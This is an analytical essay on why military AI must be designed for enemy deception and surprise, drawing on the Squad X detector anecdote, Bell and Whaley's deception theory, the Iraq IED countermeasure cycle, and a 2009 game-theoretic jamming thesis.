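# Enemy surprise and deception as a design requirement for military AI

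## What surprise and deception mean for a machine that learns from data

Military AI systems are used against people who want them to fail. An enemy who knows that an algorithm is searching camera images for soldiers can hide, feed it false signals, or move in a way its builders never considered. US defense planners expect this and have accounted for it in their policy on autonomous weapons since 2012.

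Eight U.S. Marines once evaded a detector that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing, under a program called Squad X, to warn infantry of people approaching. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told the story to the defense analyst Paul Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. For six days the Marines walked around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day they tried to reach the sensor and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling the whole way. One stripped a fir tree and carried it in front of him. This is an anecdote about a detector with six days of training data, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it does not indicate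 what AI could do in 2023.

The United States created DARPA in response to the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. The agency's stated mission is to create and prevent technological surprise. It is part of what is now called the Department of War, and it pays outside teams to prove that an idea can work. Other organizations then have to turn the results into equipment.

A DARPA research program that began in 2019 treated enemy behavior as novelty, by which the agency means a situation that breaks an assumption built into the system. An engineer could instead treat the cardboard box as one more odd input that better statistics will average out. The question is why DARPA chose its approach, and whether tests and wars have supported it.

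### How a learned model comes to work

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label, such as "truck". Programmers used to write the rules by hand, but a learned classifier gets its rules from examples. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, described the procedure in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, a report on Russian camouflage in Ukraine. Developers feed in a very large number of labeled images, and the algorithm works out which colors, patterns, textures and gradients go with which label. Nothing in this procedure teaches the algorithm that a truck has an engine and carries a load. If most of the trucks in the examples are forest green, the classifier may rely heavily on green paint to identify a truck.

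The developers adjust the model until its average error on the examples is small. In symbols, they look for the settings θ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(h_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

where *x* is an example, *y* its correct label, *h* the model's answer, and *L* a penalty for getting it wrong. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) gives this as the traditional method and names its premise: the data in training and the data in testing follow the same distribution. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, splits the premise in two. The examples are independent, so each arises separately from the others, and they are identically distributed, so all of them come from one source.

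Testing usually rests on the same premise. Developers measure accuracy on examples they held back from training. In the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI systems, the validation set comes from the same population as the training set, and the ordinary test set may come from it too. A score of 98 percent on such a set shows how well the system handles that population, but not how it would handle somersaults. Scharre calls reading more into the score "mistaking performance for competence". For this reason, the manual adds an independent test set that testers keep from the developers and that includes examples from outside the training distribution.

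Unlike a classifier, a planner chooses actions, and for that it needs some model of the world. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), a paper from a Navy research center and its partners, describes two ways to get one. Engineers can write the model, which then contains what they know about and consider important, or an algorithm can learn the connections present in training data. Neither kind of model covers changes an opponent might make later.

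### Noise, distribution shift and an opponent who adapts

Some of the variation in what a system observes is noise, meaning that it does not depend on what the system does or where it is weak. Examples are grain in the image and gusts of wind that shake the camera. Averaging handles noise well. Suppose a detector misses a walking man in one video frame out of five, and the misses are independent. The chance of missing him in five frames in a row is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in three thousand. That calculation does not apply to the Marines under the box, because the same box caused the miss in every frame. The detector would probably have kept missing them for another hundred frames.

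Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers trained a system on and the data it meets in use. It remains a problem, and *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) warns that it can severely degrade models that look robust on data like their training data. The paper lists changes in sensors, environments and patterns of use among the causes. Scharre rightly applies the term to the Marines, but the term doesn't distinguish a shift caused by an enemy from one caused by winter.

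*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) distinguishes "natural" shift from changes made by an adversary, who alters an input in order to change the prediction. Snow falls whether or not a detector works badly in it, but an enemy chooses the change after watching what the system does. If the developers fix one weakness, the enemy starts looking for another. An opponent who behaves like this is an adaptive adversary.

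An average test score does not show how well a model will perform against an enemy who knows its weaknesses. Imagine a detector that misses 2 percent of approaches in testing, all of them by people who crawl. If intruders move the way the people in the test did, it will miss one in fifty. An intruder who has found out about crawling will get past it every time, even though the detector has not changed and its average score is still 98 percent. Goodfellow's *A Research Agenda* (2019) explains that designers assume inputs come from the natural distribution of the data, while an adversary supplies inputs from a different one, often choosing each input to make the model's loss as large as possible. Training reduces the average loss, which can still leave the loss high on the inputs an adversary looks for. The best-studied of these inputs are adversarial examples, which someone has altered on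 purpose so that a model gets them wrong.

Evidence suggests that remedies for ordinary shift do not work against adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) finds that the common remedies for covariate shift, a change in the inputs that should leave the right answer unchanged, do not help. A newer remedy lets a model keep updating itself on the unlabeled inputs it receives in use. This can recover much of the performance lost to natural shift, but it also gives an attacker a new means of attack. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* explains that someone who controls part of a batch of inputs can influence the model's predictions on the rest of the batch.

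When people retrain a classifier by hand to counter a deception, the opponent can respond with a new one. In 2026, Russian forces in Ukraine began painting white stripes on trucks, apparently to confuse AI-guided drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the other side would need to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the paint and restart the cycle. How well the stripes work is uncertain. According to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, it depends on the sensors, the algorithms and whether thermal cameras are in use. This kind of cycle is older than machine learning, and American forces in Iraq went through it with roadside bombs.

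### Hiding the real and showing the false

Military writers had a theory of deception long before anyone used a classifier to identify vehicles. In *Cheating* (1982), J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley define deception as "the advantageous distortion of perceived reality" and sort every case of it, from insects to armies, into two groups, hiding the real and showing the false. Showing always involves some hiding, because a false object works only while the truth stays hidden. Each group has three methods. The descriptions below follow Bell and Whaley, and the last column applies them to machines.

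| Method | What the deceiver does | A version aimed at a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (hiding) | Blends into the background or becomes invisible | A missile crew keeps its radar off, so a listening sensor picks up nothing |
| Repackaging (hiding) | Makes the real thing look like something harmless or irrelevant | A Marine walks behind a fir tree |
| Dazzling (hiding) | Confounds a pursuer who already knows the target is there | A jammer floods a radar that has found an aircraft |
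| Mimicking (showing) | Copies a real thing | A dummy launcher has the outline of a real one |
| Inventing (showing) | Creates a new, false reality | A few transmitters imitate the radio traffic of a unit that does not exist |
| Decoying (showing) | Draws the pursuer away from something it has found | A loud transmitter drives away from a headquarters |

(Soldiers use "decoy" more loosely, for any false object or signal that they want the enemy to take for a real one.)

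The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) turns these categories into a procedure for planners. The planner first decides what the enemy should perceive. The false story has to be credible, simple and consistent, and hold up when the enemy checks it against other sources. The planner then studies the pattern of the real operation, works out what to remove from it or add to it, and does the same for the false operation. This procedure applies almost directly to machine learning, because a trained classifier has learned which patterns go with which labels, and deceiving it means changing the pattern it receives.

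An enemy can usually attack an automated weapon at several points. A sensor turns light, heat or radio waves into data, and the enemy can reduce the signal that reaches it or send a false one. Chadwick and colleagues recount that Serbian forces surprised NATO in the 1999 Kosovo war by controlling the radar emissions of their missile units. A classifier then turns the data into a label. An object can hide from the classifier by looking different from the pattern it learned, and a dummy needs to match only enough of the pattern to get the label. Stripes on a truck may hide it from the software but not from a human drone operator, since, as Humphreys noted, a person can easily spot a striped truck.

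Developers could loosen the pattern a detector looks for so that it also catches disguised vehicles, but it might then flag civilian vehicles too. De Cubber pointed out that a detector that has learned to find military buses should not generalize to school buses.

The planner is the last link, and it receives every false label from the links before it. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) argues that deception should now target this whole automated chain as well as the enemy commander. Maurin fought with Ukrainian forces at Pokrovsk and founded a company that makes decoys. He has seen a fake radio call draw Russian soldiers out of a bunker, but he describes the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not something he has observed.

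### Surprise as a broken expectation

Deception is something one side does, while surprise is an effect on the other side and can occur without deception. James Wirtz writes in *Theory of Surprise*, a lecture on why surprise attacks succeed, that surprise "exists in the mind of the victim". A machine may have no mind in Wirtz's sense, but it has something that functions as an expectation. For a classifier this is the distribution of its training data, and for a planner it is the values in its model of the world.

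Chadwick and colleagues built a simulation that shows what happens when such a value goes out of date. An AI agent controls a fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding two missile launchers. The agent completes the mission as long as the missiles keep their original range, but when the experimenters increase the range, the launchers shoot the jet down. The agent may still identify and locate the launchers correctly and be wrong only about their range. It does not detect the change, so it keeps sending aircraft and losing them.

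Human victims of surprise tend to recover quickly. Wirtz points to Pearl Harbor, where the first wave of Japanese aircraft apparently suffered few casualties, but by the time the second wave left about two hours later, the attackers had lost 29 planes. Six months later, at Midway, the Americans were expecting a carrier attack and won. A planner with a fixed world model can't adapt like this unless somebody designs a way for it to do so.

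War is ordinarily a contest in which each side reacts to the other. Wirtz describes how surprise removes the reacting opponent for a time, leaving the attacker with "a stochastic exercise", a matter of driving times and odds. A developer who minimizes average error also calculates as though nobody were reacting, but without having achieved the surprise that justifies the attacker's assumption.

Wirtz also discusses the strategist Michael Handel's paradox that the riskier a plan looks, the less the victim expects it, which makes it less risky. Something similar probably happens with training data, because people are unlikely to have recorded examples of a tactic that seems absurd, such as somersaulting 300 meters toward an alert sentry.

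An enemy does not have to do something new to achieve surprise. Bell and Whaley describe how General Sherman advanced on Atlanta in 1864 along a single railway line. The Confederates knew that he had to follow it, and he knew that they knew. At each engagement he could still go to the left or right of the line, and in all but one he surprised them about where he would attack. The defenders were familiar with both options but expected the wrong one. A database of every paint scheme and disguise would not protect a system from that kind of surprise, so it is hard to reduce the whole problem to novelty.

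### In what sense this is a requirement

The word "requirement" covers two different things here. DARPA's solicitations, the documents with which it invites researchers to propose work, set robustness to deception and to novelty as research goals. A team that falls short has produced a weaker result, but no weapon is delayed as a result. Chadwick and colleagues, who worked under the agency's novelty program, forecast that this capability "will be required" before AI can take the role that planners envision for it in critical missions.

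Test policy has more force. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version also named adaptive adversaries, but without the phrase about countermeasures. It required testing and training to "ensure" the result, and Scharre, annotating the new text for the think tank CNAS (2023), called the change to "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement.

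The policy also has gaps. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it probably would not cover a detector that only warns a squad, like the one the Marines beat. The 2024 test manual focuses on supervised learning, which uses labeled examples, and leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

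## Roadside bombs and the countermeasure cycle, 2003 to 2011

The Pentagon first wrote adaptive adversaries into its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, just after American troops had left Iraq, where they had fought such an opponent for more than eight years. The insurgents' main weapon was the improvised explosive device (IED), a homemade bomb usually hidden in or beside a road. Monthly IED incidents rose from 22 in June 2003 to more than 600 in June 2004 and more than 2,000 by June 2006, according to *Defeating the IED*, a paper Walter Carr (2011) wrote as a Marine Corps major. Rick Atkinson (2007) reports in *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces*, the opening article of a Washington Post series, that IEDs had caused nearly two-thirds of the 3,100 American combat deaths in Iraq by September 2007.

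Records of the roadside bombs show, with dates and numbers, how an enemy responds to a device that works. They are therefore relevant to the design of military AI, even though none of the American equipment described here learned from data.

### A weapon that armies already knew

Western armies had met bombs like these in Vietnam and Northern Ireland, and Carr notes that Che Guevara described radio-detonated ones in 1960. Remedies also existed. In *Improvised Explosive Devices in Iraq, 2003-09*, a study for the U.S. Army War College, Andrew Smith (2011) points out that more than 20 years earlier, South African engineers had perfected a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts from below. British forces had used radio jammers in Northern Ireland for almost as long. But the U.S. Army owned only ten sets of vehicles for finding mines along roads, and its plans to replace its whole combat fleet included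 no successor to them.

Smith, an Australian brigadier, argues that a threat "need not be completely novel" to surprise an army, as long as the army did not anticipate it and its commanders cannot counter it with what they have on the spot. Carr writes that American doctrine relied on speed and unpredictability to avoid minefields, an attitude he sums up as "we'll go where the mines ain't". But an occupying army drives the same roads every day, and this one carried its supplies in unarmored trucks, so the assumption failed even though nobody had invented anything new.

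Smith breaks surprise and recovery into a cycle. The table gives his stages with the events he assigns to them.

| Stage | What happens | In Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | The enemy cancels out some part of a force's capability | In August and September 2003, bombs kill more Americans than guns, rockets and mortars combined |
| Recognition | Leaders realize that familiar equipment and habits may not work | General John Abizaid asks Washington for a "Manhattan-like project" in October 2003 |
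| Tactical response | Units do what they can with what they have | Soldiers improvise "hillbilly armor" for their vehicles |
| Institutional response | The defense establishment changes its organization, equipment, training, research, industry, budget and policy | A 12-person Army task force grows by February 2006 into the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) |

(Carr dates Abizaid's request to 2004.) The cycle closes when the force has regained its earlier advantage.

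Smith measures the response from October 2003, when casualty figures showed that something new was happening. Monthly deaths from bombs kept climbing, with sharp peaks during insurgent offensives, until they began a sustained fall in late 2007. By mid-2008 they were back to their mid-2003 level. Smith compiled these figures from Pentagon press releases. He acknowledges that they leave out contractors and allied troops, count deaths but not injuries, and undercount Marines, because the Marine Corps stopped disclosing causes of death in 2004. The trend is probably right, since it agrees with other public counts, but the true numbers were higher.

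Units in Iraq adjusted quickly, as the defenders of Pearl Harbor had, but the United States took two and a half years after the first bomb death of the occupation to create the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO). Smith found that the counter-bomb effort expanded each time after a jump in deaths, so casualties seem to have prompted the expansions. He estimates that the United States may need five to six years to respond completely to a surprise of this size in a war that does not threaten its survival.

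### From wire to radio and back to wire

In *The Adaptability of Iraqi Insurgents*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2005) relayed Newsweek's account of how the cycle began. At first, a man waited near the road and set off the bomb through a wire. American troops got good at spotting and killing these triggermen, so the insurgents replaced the wire with a radio signal. The Pentagon then supplied jammers to block the signal and, according to Newsweek, finished equipping its forces in the spring of 2005. The first jammers had reached Iraq before the end of 2003, however, so the sequence was less orderly than this account suggests.

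The jammers apparently helped. In March 2005 General Richard Cody, the Army's vice chief of staff, announced the purchase of more than 8,000 and credited the devices with helping to cut bomb casualties by 40 percent (*Army Snaps Up Jammers*, 2005). He also warned that they were "no silver bullet". By then insurgents had found a way around at least one model. Its maker, TMC Design, approached the Army with an upgrade that month, but the Army took two months just to invite the company to its laboratory for a test (*Buying Regs Gumming Up IED Fight*, 2005).

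Many jammers blocked only the frequencies programmed into them. *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop* (Atkinson, 2007) describes how the military tried to keep the settings current in early 2006. An Army intelligence officer logged the frequencies insurgents used in a file known as the Mother of All Spreadsheets, and a Navy engineer compared them with the capabilities of 14 kinds of jammer. Specialists in the United States worked out new settings and emailed them to Iraq. This took weeks, and by the time the settings arrived, the spreadsheet contained new frequencies. In some areas, 70 percent of the bombs had radio triggers.

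The jammer crews had to deal with both radio noise and an adaptive adversary. The noise came from 27 million Iraqis with unregulated cellphones and walkie-talkies and from the radios of about 150,000 coalition troops. It varied by neighborhood, season and time of day, and the Pentagon spent millions of dollars trying to reproduce it in laboratories and on a test range in Arizona. The jammers also interfered with each other. Marine models transmitted all the time, while Army models listened first and transmitted when they detected a suspicious signal. Carr writes that the Marine jammers kept setting off the Army ones until they overheated. Hundreds of Navy electronic warfare specialists, who began arriving in April 2006, sorted out much of this. But tuning the jammers could not stop the insurgents from switching to triggers that didn't use radio.

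American planners wanted insurgents to give up radio-controlled bombs. Their strategy was "Put them back on the wire", because a man using a command wire has to stay close to his bomb, where soldiers can find him. Over the next 18 months, radio-controlled bombs fell to 10 percent of all bombs in Iraq, and command-wire bombs rose to 40 percent. But more than a quarter of all bombs soon had victim-operated triggers, which the passing soldier or vehicle sets off. These need no triggerman, so they defeated the purpose of the strategy. The attacks also continued, with 20,781 in the first seven months of 2007, or one every 15 minutes.

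The insurgents had partly returned to their original method. A defender who based priorities on the 2006 spreadsheet would have bought better jammers just as radio triggers were disappearing. A mathematical jamming game from 2009 models this kind of mistake.

American soldiers also used deception. Some victim-operated bombs had infrared sensors, which react to the heat of a passing vehicle. Carr reports that soldiers hung a heat source out in front of their trucks to set the bombs off early. JIEDDO turned the idea into a device called Rhino. The sensor was a very simple classifier that recognized a vehicle by its heat alone, so soldiers could fool it with a decoy heat source.

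### Armor and the bombs beneath it

In 2003 and 2004 many American soldiers drove unarmored Humvees in Iraq. When armored ones arrived, insurgents turned to more powerful charges. Prospect's *The IED tussle* reports that instructors in California told Marines to expect the enemy to get around any new measure in two weeks. The two-week figure was the instructors' rule of thumb, not a measurement.

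By July 2005 the military had delivered all 9,727 armored Humvees that commanders had requested for Iraq. On August 3 a bomb buried under a road near Haditha destroyed a much heavier vehicle, a 26-ton armored personnel carrier, and killed 14 Marines. Atkinson (2007), in *You can't armor your way out of this problem*, calls the attack a "light-bulb moment" for both the insurgents and the Pentagon. Over the following year, attacks of this type in western Iraq rose from a few a month to an average of four a day.

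The number of bombs was a poor measure of the danger. In mid-2007, deep-buried bombs made up only 15 percent of the total but caused more than half of coalition deaths. Explosively formed penetrators, which are designed to pierce armor, made up about 3 percent of bombs but had caused 17 percent of American bomb deaths since 2004.

The Pentagon responded with the Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle (MRAP), a heavy truck with the V-shaped hull. Forces in Iraq asked for 1,169 better-protected vehicles in June 2005, but the program to supply them did not start until November 2006. Smith credits a new defense secretary, Robert Gates, with then speeding it up. The program cost over $22 billion, and the military had delivered 15,000 MRAPs to Iraq and Afghanistan by January 2010. A Marine general called the MRAP "four to five times safer" than an armored Humvee, though Pentagon officials conceded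 that penetrators and large buried bombs could still defeat it. Carr writes that the terrain in Afghanistan kept troops from using the heavy vehicles effectively, and that casualties per attack there rose well above the 2009 level in Iraq.

### Going after the people who made them

Armor and jammers did not stop bomb-makers from trying again. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008) notes that soldiers may never learn that a jammer has worked. They drive past, and the bomb stays in place, where it can kill someone else. Records of explosions therefore include the jammers' failures but few of their successes.

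JIEDDO divided its work into defeating the device, attacking the network and training the force. These received 56, 30 and 12 percent of its money in the 2007 and 2008 budgets. Attacking the network meant finding the financiers, suppliers and builders. Forensic teams searched blast sites for fingerprints and for construction habits that pointed to a particular builder, drones watched suspects' houses, and soldiers raided them. Bomb-makers find it harder to evade this approach by changing equipment, because a new trigger does not help someone whom investigators have already identified.

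JIEDDO's director told the committee that its intelligence center had supported 213 missions in 18 months and that these had killed or captured 691 high-value targets. The committee objected that such numbers are meaningful only if someone can connect them to a fall in effective attacks. A separate military study counted 185 efforts across the Department of Defense to attack hostile networks and found that nobody was coordinating them.

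### What the response cost

By November 2008, JIEDDO and its predecessors had received nearly $14 billion, not counting the armed services' own spending. JIEDDO had put more than $2.3 billion into jamming and fielded over 37,000 jammers. *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War* (Shachtman, 2011) gives a later total of more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion. That is about $340,000 per jammer, compared with about $72,000 under one contract that Atkinson reported, so the $17 billion probably includes more than the hardware.

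The Pentagon also spent more than $2 million training honeybees to stick out their tongues when they smelled explosives. The bees learned to do it, but the general in charge of the counter-bomb task force wondered how a platoon would manage them, and the Pentagon eventually withdrew its support.

Speed was a bigger problem than money. JIEDDO aimed to find and develop a countermeasure in 4 to 12 months, and to deploy and assess it within 12 to 24. This was fast by Pentagon standards, but if the Marines' two-week rule was even roughly right, the insurgents could have changed their methods many times before a single countermeasure completed the process. Carr makes the same point about expensive technology in general. A bomb-maker builds each device on the spot and can alter the next one, while a manufacturer needs months to redesign a jammer. Carr thinks JIEDDO's most effective measures were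 simple ones such as armor, mine rollers and closed-circuit cameras.

### Did the countermeasures work?

Bombs killed 92 American troops in Iraq in May 2007 and 11 in May 2008, according to Microwave Journal's *Road Hazards*. Pentagon officials attributed the drop to the new MRAPs, and also to better intelligence, better training and more help from Iraqis.

*How the IED Won*, a War on the Rocks article by Jason Shell, a Navy bomb-disposal officer who served in both wars, disputes the story of tactical success. Shell accepts that the equipment improved the odds in any single encounter. In both wars, the share of bombs that troops found and cleared rose from 40 percent in the early months to 60 percent by the end of 2011. In Iraq, the number of attacks per casualty rose from 5 to 20. But Shell argues that this was nowhere near enough to make insurgents abandon the weapon, because a $265 bomb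 could disable a $525,000 vehicle. At 20 bombs per casualty, insurgents would still spend only about $5,300 on the devices for each casualty.

Shell also explains the decline differently. Attacks in Iraq began to fall steeply in June 2007, six months into a surge of American troops and in the same month that more Sunni tribesmen began working with the Americans against the insurgency. In Afghanistan, the number of attacks per casualty worsened, falling from 14 to 11 by 2010. Coalition casualties there fell after Afghan forces took the lead, but attacks on the Afghan forces rose by 124 percent that year. Shell concludes that the military did no better against the bombs than it did against the insurgencies.

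Attacks per casualty is a weak measure of success, and the House committee had objected to it in 2008. Suppose insurgents set off 100 bombs a week and cause 20 casualties. If armor makes each bomb a quarter as effective and the insurgents respond by setting off 400 a week, the measure improves from 5 attacks per casualty to 20, but there are still 20 casualties a week.

Shell is right about the overall decline, and Carr and Smith, whose work supports the adaptation story, largely agree with him. Carr thinks the bombs lost their strategic influence in Iraq because the insurgency was defeated. Smith warns that changes in the insurgency could explain changes in the number of bomb deaths. His claim that the American cycle was closing rests mostly on signs such as regular budgets and permanent units, which show a settled routine but not a regained advantage. He also concedes that the same bombs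 surprised the United States again in Afghanistan.

But a weakening insurgency does not explain why the mix of triggers changed, since less fighting alone would probably have reduced bombs of every kind by roughly the same proportion. The share of radio triggers, once 70 percent in some areas, was just under half of the total by the summer of 2006 and later fell to 10 percent, while attacks continued at a very high rate. Insurgents switched to other triggers, including wire, as American planners had predicted. This is good evidence that the jammers changed what the insurgents did, even if they did not decide the war.

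The countermeasure cycle is weaker evidence that the insurgents were inventive. Carr points out that mines, booby traps and remote detonation were all old, and suspects that officials called the threat new to avoid blame for failing to foresee it. In most of the changes described above, the insurgents switched from one known method to another. Their advantage was that they could switch quickly and at little cost.

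### The lesson, and the missing link to DARPA

The House Armed Services Committee wrote that "as attackers change frequencies and methods of attack, jammers must also be changed." The people behind the slogan about the wire went further and planned for the enemy's next move. A countermeasure that works changes the threat it was built for, so its designers need to ask what the enemy will do in response. By 2008 JIEDDO had a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. JIEDDO's director, Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, defined victory as making the bombs so risky and costly that the enemy "will move onto something else", which would have meant a new threat. Shell reports that insurgents did take up other weapons, including hobby drones carrying grenades, but also kept using the bombs.

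JIEDDO's successor organization took on a more modest mission, "to prepare for and adapt to battlefield surprise". Smith similarly argues that preparing for every possible threat could consume a defense budget, and he recommends getting better at recognizing and responding to surprises. He offers Australia as a partial counterexample. Its defense establishment reacted more slowly than the American one, but it already had a blast-resistant truck, ordered to defend its own territory. Australia suffered no combat deaths in Iraq, which Smith attributes partly to luck and partly to its freedom to avoid the most dangerous areas.

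The connection between these bombs and DARPA's research on novelty is best treated as an analogy, because the agency's stated reasons for the program do not support a direct link. In its announcement, DARPA (2019) listed "an adversary's surprise actions" alongside changing weather and unfamiliar terrain as things that AI handled badly. The background section of the solicitation, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), discusses the shortcomings of earlier AI methods, from expert systems to self-driving cars, and does not mention roadside bombs. Chadwick and colleagues chose Kosovo as their historical example of military novelty.

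The countermeasure cycle is a useful analogy for military AI. The return to command wire counts as novelty in DARPA's sense because it broke an assumption, even though the method was old. A jammer's list of frequencies is an explicit assumption about the enemy, which technicians can correct by adding a frequency. But jamming also relies on the implicit assumption that the bomb contains a radio receiver, and when that is wrong, adding frequencies doesn't help. In Iraq, people had to notice the difference and find another approach, which often took months. DARPA wanted AI systems that could do this themselves while in use.

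## Why past attacks mislead the defender, a jamming game from 2009

The specialists who tuned American jammers in Iraq worked from records of the frequencies insurgents had recently used. In *Risk of Using Past to Predict Future*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Dayton (2009) asked whether recent attacks are a good guide to the next one. The thesis compares two ways of setting a jammer. One assumes that insurgents will keep choosing triggers as they have so far, and the other that they will choose whatever does the most harm. The model is small, and a reader can use its numbers to separate noise from an enemy who adapts.

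### Thirty watts and fifteen triggers

The model contains 15 radio triggers, from key fobs and garage door openers to cell phones, which together use 21 frequency bands. Each trigger has a damage score between 1 and 1.5 and a power requirement, the number of watts the jammer must put on each of the trigger's bands to block it. A garage door opener uses one band, and blocking it takes half a watt. The most harmful trigger, Cell Phone 3, can use any of four bands, and each takes 3 watts to block, for a total of 12 watts. Blocking all 15 triggers would take 45.2 watts. The jammer has 30, so its crew must leave some triggers unblocked.

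Phones have higher damage scores because, Dayton reasons, nobody would want to set off a very large bomb from within a garage door opener's short range. But Dayton found no published data linking triggers to the size of the explosion, and the thesis uses mock-up numbers based on open sources. The scores are relative, so an average of 0.463 per attack means a little under half the damage of an unjammed garage-opener bomb. The model covers only jammers that transmit continuously, and it ignores background radio traffic, which caused much trouble in Iraq.

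### Two ways to choose a setting

The data-driven crew counts recent attacks. Let *q* be a trigger's share of those attacks and *d* its damage score, and let *Z* be 1 if a setting blocks the trigger and 0 if it does not. The crew looks for the setting that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{15} q_i\, d_i\,(1 - Z_i)$$

without using more than 30 watts. This resembles the way developers train a classifier, by minimizing the average loss over past examples. The result is a single setting, which the crew uses until new data arrive.

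The other approach treats jamming as a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. The insurgents choose a trigger and the crew chooses a setting, and neither sees the other's choice first. The crew does worse if it is predictable. Suppose a jammer can block only one of two triggers, a phone that does 2 units of damage and a garage opener that does 1. If the crew always blocks the phone, the insurgents use the opener and do 1 unit of damage every time. If the crew instead chooses at random, blocking the phone two-thirds of the time and the opener one-third, either trigger does an average of 2/3 of a unit (2 × 1/3 for the phone, 1 × 2/3 for the opener), even if the insurgents know the odds. Game theorists call a random choice with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy.

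Dayton computes the best mixed strategy for the full model with a linear program. Let *B* be the probability of using a setting, and let *b* be the damage a trigger does under that setting, which is zero if the setting blocks it. The crew chooses the probabilities that make *V* as small as possible, subject to

$$\sum_{k} b_{ik} B_k \le V \quad \text{for every trigger } i$$

The smallest possible *V* is the value of the game. It is the average damage when both sides use their best mixtures, and neither side can improve on it by changing only its own mixture. With 30 watts the value is 0.463, and the crew's best mixture uses 14 settings. It leaves Cell Phone 3 open about 31 percent of the time and the garage opener about 46 percent. The crew leaves more harmful triggers open less often, so all 15 triggers do the same average damage.

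This calculation uses no attack data, but it needs a complete list of what the enemy can use. In *Military Decision and Game Theory*, Haywood (1954) had already compared game theory with American military doctrine, which told commanders to judge their options in light of the enemy's capabilities and which Haywood called conservative.

### What the simulation found

To test the data-driven approach, Dayton simulated insurgents who use their own best mixture of triggers, such as Cell Phone 3 in 15.8 percent of attacks and a wireless doorbell in 3.6 percent. The crew observes some attacks and picks its setting. The simulation then compares the damage the crew expects with the damage it would suffer if the insurgents kept using the same mixture.

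| Attacks observed | Damage the crew expects | Damage the crew suffers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.592 |
| 20 | 0.185 | 0.518 |
| 40 | 0.271 | 0.489 |
| 80 | 0.328 | 0.477 |
| 160 | 0.378 | 0.470 |

A crew using the mixed strategy would expect 0.463 and suffer 0.463.

After 10 attacks, the data-driven crew suffers about seven times the damage it expects. Ten attacks can include at most 10 of the 15 triggers, and the crew expects no damage from leaving the others open. More generally, the crew picks the setting that looks best against one sample of attacks, and a setting can look best partly by luck.

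The gaps in the table are sampling error, because the simulated insurgents draw every trigger from the same fixed mixture, whatever the crew does. The table therefore doesn't show what happens when a clever enemy faces a defender who relies on the past. Each doubling of the number of attacks roughly halves the excess over 0.463, which falls from 0.129 after 10 attacks to 0.007 after 160. With unlimited data the crew would expect 0.463 and suffer 0.463. On its own, the table would support collecting more attack data.

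### When the enemy switches triggers

The thesis does not simulate insurgents who react, but it prints enough numbers to work out what they could do. One sample setting, based on 40 simulated attacks, blocks eight triggers and leaves seven open. Three of the open triggers never appeared in the sample. The other four are a toy's remote control and three cell phones, including Cell Phone 3, and they made up 25 percent of the attacks. The crew therefore expects damage of

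$$0.025(1) + 0.025(1.4) + 0.075(1.4) + 0.125(1.5) \approx 0.35$$

In the insurgents' actual mixture, the seven open triggers make up about 36 percent of attacks. The same calculation with the true shares gives about 0.48. The modest difference is again due to sampling error.

If the insurgents find out which triggers still work and use only Cell Phone 3, every attack does damage of 1.5. That is more than four times what the crew expected, and the most the insurgents could do to a crew without a jammer.

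Better data would not have prevented this. Even a crew that knew the insurgents' exact mixture would have to choose a setting, and any 30-watt setting leaves at least one trigger unjammed. Insurgents who know the setting can use that trigger and do damage of at least 1, the minimum for any trigger. The crew's mixed strategy limits expected damage to 0.463 because the insurgents don't know which setting they will face.

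Randomizing the jammer's setting stops protecting the crew once the insurgents can find out which setting is in use and respond to it. Dayton notes that an enemy with a spectrum analyzer, a device that displays radio signals by frequency, can monitor a jammer and change triggers to suit. The crew therefore has to draw a new setting before the insurgents can act on the old one. In Iraq, specialists took weeks to work out and distribute new settings, so a crew would have needed all 14 in advance.

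The mixed strategy also has a drawback that is missing from the thesis. Dayton writes that if the insurgents depart from their best mixture, the crew does even better than the value of the game. This isn't true in the main example, because the crew's mixture makes all 15 triggers equally harmful on average. Insurgents who had only garage door openers would still cause an average harm of 0.463 per attack. A crew that relied on data from past attacks would notice the openers, block them with half a watt and suffer no harm.

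So the data-driven crew does better against an enemy who can't or won't change, but much worse against one who can. The insurgents in Iraq did change, by moving away from radio triggers.

### Staging attacks to mislead the data

An enemy who knows that the crew relies on attack data can also choose attacks to mislead the crew. Dayton imagines insurgents who, for two months, use only garage door openers to set off small bombs, so the crew sets its jammers against them. In the third month the insurgents switch to four-band cell phones and very large bombs. Dayton calls the example extreme and very unlikely.

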